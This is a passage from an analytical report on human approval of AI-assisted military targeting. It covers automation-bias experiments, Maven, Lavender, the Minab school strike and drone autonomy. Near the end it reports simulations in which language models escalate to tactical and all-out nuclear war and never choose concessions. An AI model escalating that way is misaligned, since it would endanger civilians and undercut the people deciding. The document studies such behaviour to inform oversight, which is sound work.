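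The evidence for the curve is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. The percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the advice's influence, only part of which was harmful. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of some 9,000 participants fully answered both factual questions about AI. Most participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, which is hardly better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to refuse advice.

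### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis of errors covers only the easier rounds, because the harder ones hid an important feature, so nobody could have checked the advice.

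| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They also responded to the more useful label, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a source labeled well-tested as for one labeled still in testing. Whether the source was labeled a person or an algorithm made little difference to them. Neither label made much difference to the civilians.

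The table's percentages are easy to misread because the paper describes the cadets' 516 rounds as ones in which the AI's advice contradicted the first answer, and that total is too large. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four rounds in nine came with AI advice, which makes about 520 easier rounds with advice. The 516 must therefore be nearly all of these, whether the advice was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues separately estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The ratio between the groups is about the same as in the table, but both rates are about twice as high.

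The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, then 229 rejections (44% of all rounds) would mean that they refused correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. Cadets who scored 77% in practice must often have had the right answer already, and those who kept it when the AI confirmed it were agreeing with the AI. The 44% probably includes many such rounds, so it is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

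The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better supported, and it persists after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. In their analysis, however, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The academy may select careful people, or general military training may make people careful. Testing cadets before and after the AI teaching would help identify the cause.

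The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became more familiar with AI during that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Cadets are not serving officers, and few can have approved a real strike. The experiment tested only errors of commission, because every piece of advice named an aircraft as friendly or hostile. It cannot show whether a cadet would notice something the AI had failed to mention. Training did not reduce that kind of error in Skitka's experiment.

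### Why people catch fewer errors when errors are rare

People who check a nearly perfect machine seldom find anything wrong and tend to check less over time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

Rare errors are harder to catch, even when no machine is giving advice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and the miss rate fell as the share rose. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies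 that found the same effect among radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

More reviewers may not solve the problem. In a study by Epping and colleagues, the majority verdict of seven students missed even more of the rare cells than a single student did. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about a case, adding votes makes a wrong verdict more likely. Letting any one reviewer stop a strike would avoid this, but it would usually also stop more sound strikes.

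To take an invented example, suppose targeting software gets 10 targets in 100 wrong and officers catch 8 of them, so 2 get through. A better version gets only 1 in 100 wrong, but the officers, who now rarely see an error, catch just 30% of them. Then 0.7 bad targets in 100 get through, about a third as many as before. The danger is that a commander will assume the officers still catch 80% and expect only 0.2 bad targets in 100, when the real number is more than three times as high.

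The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists became much less accurate when a machine they trusted gave wrong advice. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

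Most estimates are smaller. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. An earlier meta-analysis, summarised in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong advice made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. The effect varies widely with the task and with how much people trust the machine, so no single rate of automation bias is safe for planning a headquarters.

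### What helps people catch a machine's mistakes

A simple remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Those who judged a scenario first were less likely to copy a misleading recommendation, and the benefit came mostly when the AI was wrong. People may notice a discrepancy more easily when they have their own judgement to compare with the machine's. The participants in the radiography study also gave their own reading first, which may partly explain why wrong feedback did them so little harm.

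The West Point experiment used this remedy, since every cadet identified the aircraft before getting the AI's advice. An officer using Maven sees a yellow box around the truck from the start. Officers using such systems may therefore make more errors than the cadets did. A headquarters could hide the box until the officer had looked at the image, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

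Explaining a machine's recommendations to people has had mixed results. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Teams of people and AI did no better than when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem. An arrow pointing to a vehicle's turret might therefore help an officer, who can look at the turret. A paragraph about a suspect's telephone contacts would probably be too hard to check, and might only make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

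The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, reviewers will probably approve some bad targets just to avoid the extra work. Designers can fix this more easily than they can change how people think.

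Warnings work less reliably. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments. In the first two, people followed the AI's mistakes less when they were told how often it erred, or just that it could err. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following the AI's errors while they were using it, but it helped them once they were working without it. Skitka's students were also told that their aid was unreliable, and most still followed several of its wrong instructions.

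Planting cases with known answers is one of the best-supported ways to help people find rare targets, at least in visual searches. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only one display in ten. Mixing in 50 extra displays with feedback helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, whether half or all of the extra ones contained a T. The effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.248), accounting for about a quarter of the variation left after other effects. False alarms stayed very rare, so the gain came from better sensitivity rather than a greater readiness to report a T. Earlier researchers had tried filming the searchers, making them wait before answering and showing them which areas they had not yet looked at, but none of these methods eliminated the tendency to miss rare targets.

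The benefit depends on how closely the planted cases resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students search for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts helped them find Ts much more than Os. A targeting cell that practised on wrong addresses might get better at spotting them but no better at noticing a family in the building. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of baggage, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognise some of these as artificial. Others appear in places so easy to check that no terrorist would choose them. A screener who knows which images are tests can score well without getting better at finding bombs.

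Epping and colleagues tried a related method with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled pictures. When they also appeared in 20% of the test pictures with feedback, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Raising the share in the test pictures to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

A bigger improvement came from asking people how likely each cell was to be cancerous, instead of asking for a yes or no. Their estimates were systematically too low, so the researchers measured the error on the test pictures and corrected the estimates for the other pictures. Combining nine people's corrected estimates missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, down from 28% with nine yes-or-no answers, with false alarms at about 3%. An air-defence crew could never collect nine opinions in time, but planners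 preparing a strike on a fixed building days ahead might. They would also need a large set of past cases in which somebody had established the truth, which may be the hardest requirement to meet in war.

Even experts miss subtle errors when they check a machine's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI's scores for teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. Tests that plant only blatant errors will therefore make the check look better than it is, so they should include small errors too.

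There is much less evidence on limiting workload, although the calculations about minutes per decision suggest that workload should matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes mixed findings on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's typical mistakes, but the workshops did not measure whether they caught more errors that way. The best support for giving reviewers more time still comes from the American patent examiners, who had hours per case.

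### Ben Green's critique and what researchers have found since

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, published an influential attack on rules that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his main points. Green wrote that such rules rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do the overseeing. He saw no empirical evidence that the rules improved decisions. He also argued that they let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the harm, because a human was nominally in charge.

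Some later research supports Green. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, found that people and AI working together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse in decision tasks but better in tasks that involved creating something. Combining them improved performance when the person was better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better.

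The meta-analysis compared each pair of a person and an AI with whichever did better alone, so it does not support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes. A pair can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone. If the AI improves, the pair may improve too, but by less than the AI does.

An experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* comes closest to showing the harm that Green predicted. Participants making predictions could choose help from an algorithm or another person, and they knew that the two were equally accurate. When they had to hand over the decision completely, 66% chose the algorithm. Letting them adjust its recommendation raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in the result, but made the predictions less accurate.

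Green's pessimism now looks too general, because people in these experiments caught many of the machines' errors, and some easy changes helped them catch more. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that oversight might achieve, in increasing order of difficulty: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. The meta-analysis shows that people and machines usually do not achieve the third. But an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy by rejecting a few valid targets is still worth having if they also stop the bombing of a hospital. Average accuracy also does not measure whether a person would refuse an unlawful order, which is a main reason for keeping people in the chain of command.

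### From the laboratory to war

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, and it is hard to say which way real stakes would change their results. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose, so an officer deciding whether to kill someone may check more carefully than a student using a joystick. But the officer may also be frightened, near the end of a long shift, or under pressure from a commander waiting for an answer.

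The aircraft task gave people seven seconds to classify an aircraft, which is close to what a Patriot crew might face. It is a poor model of an analyst reviewing a list of suspected fighters, because in the easier rounds anyone who looked carefully could find the correct answer on the screen. An analyst who sees only a risk score and a machine translation may have nothing to compare them with, in which case a careful temperament won't help much.

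The machines in the experiments were also wrong far more often than any army would tolerate. Half of the advice in the aircraft studies was wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography study. Experimenters need many errors to get a result from a short session. A real targeting system should err less often. Because people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, serving officers could catch a smaller share than the cadets did.

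Most participants also worked alone, without a superior to please or a quota to meet. Kahn and colleagues accept that an army could still get bad results from well-trained officers if its procedures called for too much trust in the software. They suggest experiments with teams to test this.

Students, pilots and radiologists have all followed machines into errors, and soldiers probably would too, since there is no obvious reason why they would be exempt. Their error rates may differ, but armed forces could measure those themselves by planting bad targets in an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. The exercise would use the software the forces actually use and serving officers who have been on shift for ten hours. Running the test during a war would give a better answer, but it would be safe only if someone could guarantee that a planted target would never reach a weapon.

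## Field reports from wars: human approval of targets proposed by software

No army has published results from a test like that. Public information about officers approving targets proposed by software in real wars comes from officials, journalists and people who did the work, and its quality varies a good deal. An official body that has examined the records is usually the best source, unless it is investigating its own side. Anonymous insiders may know more than any named expert, but readers can't judge their motives. Several widely repeated claims are only inferences from the pace of bombing.

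### From sensor data to an approved strike

A fixed target such as a naval base usually starts as an entry in an intelligence database, often years before anyone attacks it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the six phases of American targeting. A commander sets objectives, officers develop and rank targets, and specialists work out which weapons would work. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the strike, and analysts assess the result. Most of the checking happens in the second phase, when officers must confirm that the place is a lawful military target and that their information is current. Military lawyers also review targets at each level of command.

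Maven speeds up the steps around this check. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a description by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, of how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, replacing eight or nine separate systems. It also ranks the aircraft that could attack and suggests which weapon to use and from which direction. Since late 2024 it has used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to scan and summarise documents. After a strike, the combined system can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The government has since barred Anthropic from military work for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and others.

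None of these functions establishes whether a building that was a barracks in 2012 is still one. Someone has to look at recent images or ask a source, which takes about as long as it did before. If every other step takes minutes instead of hours, verification becomes the slowest step, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted to cut it.

American officials first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars recounts that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said computer vision had helped find threats. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published that year showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were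 correct 84% of the time. Those figures are old, and the software has probably improved. They also cover only the recognition of objects such as trucks, which doesn't establish who uses a building.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used at least two systems to help choose targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender, by most accounts, identifies people. The army was at first proud of how fast the software worked. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that officers used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. Kochavi had direct knowledge and spoke on the record, but he didn't say how many of the other half an analyst had rejected.

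The best-known account of Lavender is by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that in the first weeks it marked as many as 37,000. The army approved Lavender's wide use about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. One officer said he had "zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that it was a man.

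If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The officers said it confused militants with police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and people who had been given a militant's old phone. Most of these people would also have been men, so checking for a man's voice would have caught few of the mistakes.

Reviewing 37,000 names for twenty seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour shifts. At twenty minutes each, the reviews would have taken about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts working the same shifts could have finished in 25 days. The army was very busy that autumn, but it could have found 50 people. If the account is accurate, commanders chose to keep the reviews this short.

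The Israeli army denies the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. The army has an obvious interest in the matter, and its official statement deals more with the software and the rules than with how long analysts actually took. The figure of 20 seconds rests mainly on one officer's description, which is good evidence that some approvals were this quick but weak evidence of how long they typically took.

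Later reporting focused less on the analysts than on their orders. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024), a New York Times investigation by Patrick Kingsley and colleagues, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. It described an order issued on 7 October 2023, within hours of Hamas's attack. The order let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had sometimes been five and had rarely reached ten. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its methods were lawful.

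The order setting the limit on civilian deaths probably mattered more than how carefully analysts checked each target, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that software proposes 100 people as fighters, 10 of them wrongly, and the rules allow 20 civilian deaths per strike, for a permitted total of 2,000. Analysts who caught all ten mistakes would lower that total to 1,800. Restoring a limit of five would lower it to 500, even with no better checking. Actual deaths would differ from permitted ones, and careful checking would still matter to the ten people wrongly marked. But an analyst with an hour for each file would still have approved most of these strikes, because the rules allowed them. If the order was wrong, someone needed to refuse it or a superior needed to withdraw it.

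### The pace of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, about 340 a day.

These rates are for weapons used, not targets reviewed. Officers had chosen many of the targets long before the war, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers normally look again at such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Nobody has published the number of reviewers. If there were 100, each working 20 hours over two days, they had two hours for each of the first 1,000 targets. If there were 10, they had 12 minutes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officers added hundreds of locations to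 potential target lists in the weeks before the war. These newer targets probably got less attention.

American commanders have said openly that AI helped. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Neither he nor Stanley has said how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed, how many it only displayed, and how many were chosen by people without it. Albergotti's sources, mostly anonymous, say that the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Klare writes that commanders can have Maven generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Both accounts could be true, since a list of every known radar station might contain only existing database entries in a different order, including any mistakes already in them.

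According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A headquarters judged by the number of targets struck has a motive to approve doubtful ones when good ones run short, though there is no public evidence that this happened in Iran.

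### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during lessons. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A UN fact-finding mission counted seven detonation points across the two sites and concluded that two missiles had hit the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The first struck the lower floor, and soon afterwards the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Just Security instead reports three missiles. It says the principal took pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and telephoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

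The school building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school had been online for years and appeared in Iranian business listings.

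In the records of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, the building was still a military site. CENTCOM officers used the agency's outdated data to set the missiles' coordinates, according to people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry. Several checks should have caught the mistake:

| Check | What the public knows | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DIA keeps its entry current | The entry still labelled the school a military target | Anonymous officials briefed on the inquiry |
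| Intelligence officers update old entries with recent images | Apparently nobody did; the inquiry examined the agency that supplies the images | Anonymous officials, partly inference |
| CENTCOM verifies the data it receives | Its officers used the old data | Anonymous officials |
| Military lawyers review the target | A review based on the same entry would have missed the error | Inference by Just Security |
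| Reviewers look again 24 to 48 hours before | They would have had little reason to doubt the entry | Inference from usual practice |
| Software compares old and new images | Unclear whether anyone asked for this | Anonymous sources |

This looks like another common-cause failure. The later checks seem to have relied on the record they were supposed to test, as at Minot, where a whiteboard repeated the error in the slides. If the record wrongly lists a building as a naval facility, a lawyer who relies on it will find that attacking the building is legal.

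The last check in the table, software that compares images, might well have noticed a new fence and a sports field, but by Albergotti's account analysts used it only on targets that a reviewer had already flagged as odd. A reviewer who saw only one image had little reason to flag anything. If the comparison ran automatically on every entry more than, say, two years old, it wouldn't depend on a reviewer's flag. The Decoder describes a similar proposal from targeting experts to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would produce many false alarms, but planners can usually wait a day before striking a fixed building.

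The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says the American military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If so, the correct information existed but did not reach the people who needed it, as with Norway's letter about its 1995 rocket launch. In response, the DIA described its analysts' work as thorough but did not directly address the reported flaws in its databases.

Nobody has said publicly whether an officer could have stopped the second missile. If the crew programmed the missiles together, no decision remained after the first one landed. If they fired them separately, someone might have had a chance to look at the damage.

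### Human error or AI?

Eleven days after the strike, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that it probably resulted from a common kind of human error. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen anonymous people in the United States and Israel, also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. Albergotti's sources said that AI would probably have avoided the mistake.

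Others suspect that the software contributed. Klare writes that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the site was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, although he calls AI's role unclear. O'Connor mentions later media reports that blame over-reliance on AI, as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old label without checking it, the software did not create the error but may have made a ten-year-old guess look like a new analysis. This is an inference, but a reasonable one, because people tend to trust neatly displayed information.

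Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the cause. By every account, people failed to correct an entry that labelled a school as a military building. Whether Maven made things worse depends on facts that remain secret: whether it put the school on the strike list, whether its display showed how old the entry was, and whether its speed left reviewers with less time.

People have made a similar mistake without such software, approving a target that nobody had checked properly. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that it was the only target the CIA had nominated in that campaign, so a large number of targets can't explain the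 failure to check this one.

Belgrade shows that human error could have been enough in Minab too, but not that AI played no part. The evidence that the error was human is fairly strong, because several news organisations heard the same thing from different people and the satellite images fit. The claim that technology was not involved is weaker, because it came early and from anonymous officials of a government that is heavily invested in Maven. Albergotti's claim that AI would have done better is speculation, since perhaps nobody ran the comparison.

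### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

Counts of the dead in Minab range from 156 to 182. The lowest counts come from the UN mission and from the town's prosecutor, whom Shalev quotes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* and a CNN report carried by KEYT give different totals, though both cite Iranian state media.

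| Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission, according to YAC News | At least 156 |
| Minab's prosecutor, according to Shalev | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
| Investigators cited by Shalev | 157, including 123 children |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| Iranian state media, according to Associated Press | 168, most of them children |
| Iranian officials, according to The New York Times | At least 175 |
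| Iranian state media, according to KEYT | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because an Iranian prosecutor had no motive to understate the toll and the UN mission reached nearly the same number. The figure of 168 appears once as a total and once as the number of children, so somebody may have misread it.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In March the Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM. Lawmakers quoted by Egypt Independent said the general submitted a first version of the report in April and CENTCOM has held it since. An official told CNN that CENTCOM needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. On 19 May, Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, which is the closest to an official American finding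 on record.

In June senators tried to block Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In July lawmakers again demanded the findings. By October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to the headline of Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and on 26 November O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

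The UN mission published its own findings in September, after interviewing 73 people for a wider report on Iran and studying satellite images, videos and munitions. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The first finding is compatible with the database error, since the school could have been targeted because it was mislabelled. The war crime finding is contested. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and an earlier Just Security analysis had argued that a war crimes prosecution would probably fail without evidence that someone knew the building was a school. The analysis considered a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic because it requires only negligence.

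Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk depends less on whether a person or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. He has found that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and says that militaries rarely ask for software features to prevent them. By that standard, the delay matters in practice, because other old entries in the same databases may be wrong in the same way, and the officers who rely on them have no published account of how this one was missed.

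### Approval without control

According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The known facts about Minab support this. Officers had the authority to remove the school from the target list, and under the usual procedure at least one of them approved it. That approval decided whether the missiles were launched, but it did not protect the children, because those who gave it apparently did not know a school was there.

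Feldstein says operators have an "exceedingly small" time to review each target. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, worries that approval could become a formality. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there is a risk of relying too much on machines and cutting short human review. His warning carries extra weight because he built the programme. None of the three has given a measured review time from the Iran war, so their criticisms are informed inferences about what probably happened in the headquarters. The analysts at CSIS, who think Maven can save time without losing rigour, are also inferring.

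### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drone crews hand part of an attack to software mainly because the radio link fails. A crew usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video. Russian jamming can cut the signal, and so can a hill or a row of trees when the drone drops towards its target. Ukrainian companies therefore sell modules that steer the drone for the last stretch. The operator selects a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone keeps flying at it after the video cuts out.

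Kateryna Bondar (2025) of CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of each range, a crew would need about seven drones per hit without it and between one and two with it. Crews have good reason to want it, because they are short of drones and in danger whenever they launch one. The estimate relies partly on people in the industry, who have products to sell, and the hit rates probably vary a lot with the amount of jamming.

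A person still chooses the target in these attacks, as crews firing the Zaunkönig torpedo did, but gives up the chance to call the drone off. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside a truck. Where jamming would have cut the link, though, the operator would have lost that chance anyway, and a drone with no guidance might have come down anywhere. Some crews instead use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming doesn't affect these, and the operator keeps control until impact, but the cable limits the range and can snag.

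There is much less evidence for drones that choose their own targets. In 2023 David Hambling reported in New Scientist that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had carried out attacks without an operator on a small scale, and that it could recognise 64 types of military object. The claim comes from the manufacturer, and nobody outside the company has confirmed a particular attack.

Technical limits seem to hold such weapons back. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), said automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is more believable than most manufacturers' claims because it doesn't help sales. It also suggests that this limit may not last. If the software becomes able to detect camouflaged targets, crews facing jamming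 will have a strong reason to let it choose targets, and the risk to civilians will depend on how well it can tell them from soldiers.

### Records that would settle the argument

Armed forces could resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing how their software works. In the case of Iran, the most useful figures would be the number of reviewers, the time each spent with a file open, and the share of proposed targets they rejected, with separate shares for targets proposed by software and by people. The age of each target's database entry on the day of approval would show how many other targets relied on information as old as Minab's.

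Rejection rates would still not measure how many bad targets officers approved. Independent analysts could estimate that number by drawing 500 of the 13,000 targets at random and comparing each with the images available when officers approved it. If they found no mislabelled civilian buildings, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.6%, which would allow for as many as 78 such buildings in the whole campaign.

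In Gaza, the most useful evidence would be the sample behind Lavender's reported 90% accuracy, including who checked the names and what they counted as correct. Israel could also publish how often analysts removed a name and how long they took, which would directly test the officer's claim of 20 seconds per target. In Ukraine, video of attacks that drones finished alone would show how often they hit something other than what the operator had selected. A drone that has lost its link sends no video, so crews would need a second drone to film the impact.

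## Simulations and incident reports: AI systems acting under human supervision

Unlike Maven, which recommends targets for a person to act on, an AI agent can act on its own. An agent is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, with access to tools like a web browser, and it can work through a long task while people supervise it. Its safety depends on the agent holding back where a sensible person would, and on its supervisors noticing in time when it departs from its instructions. Researchers have studied restraint mainly in simulated crises. Most of the evidence on supervision comes from incident reports that AI companies and outside evaluators published in 2026.

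### Nuclear crisis games

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes two early studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have kept the basic method.

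In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. That is 20 games, so the only exception must be the one in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne's program occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession to the other side.

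GPT-5.2 seemed the most cautious of the three models in games without a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those games, but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so the scenarios themselves may explain some of the change. Even so, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it behaves.

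The design of the games probably encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, one of the two national leaders had a risk-tolerant personality, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A model that plays such a leader ruthlessly may just be playing well, so its moves are weak evidence of what it would recommend to a real president. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". No human teams played the same games, so the 95% can't be compared with a human rate.

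Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked eight models standalone multiple-choice questions. They varied the countries and wording across 151 scenarios, 76 of them crises that could escalate, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

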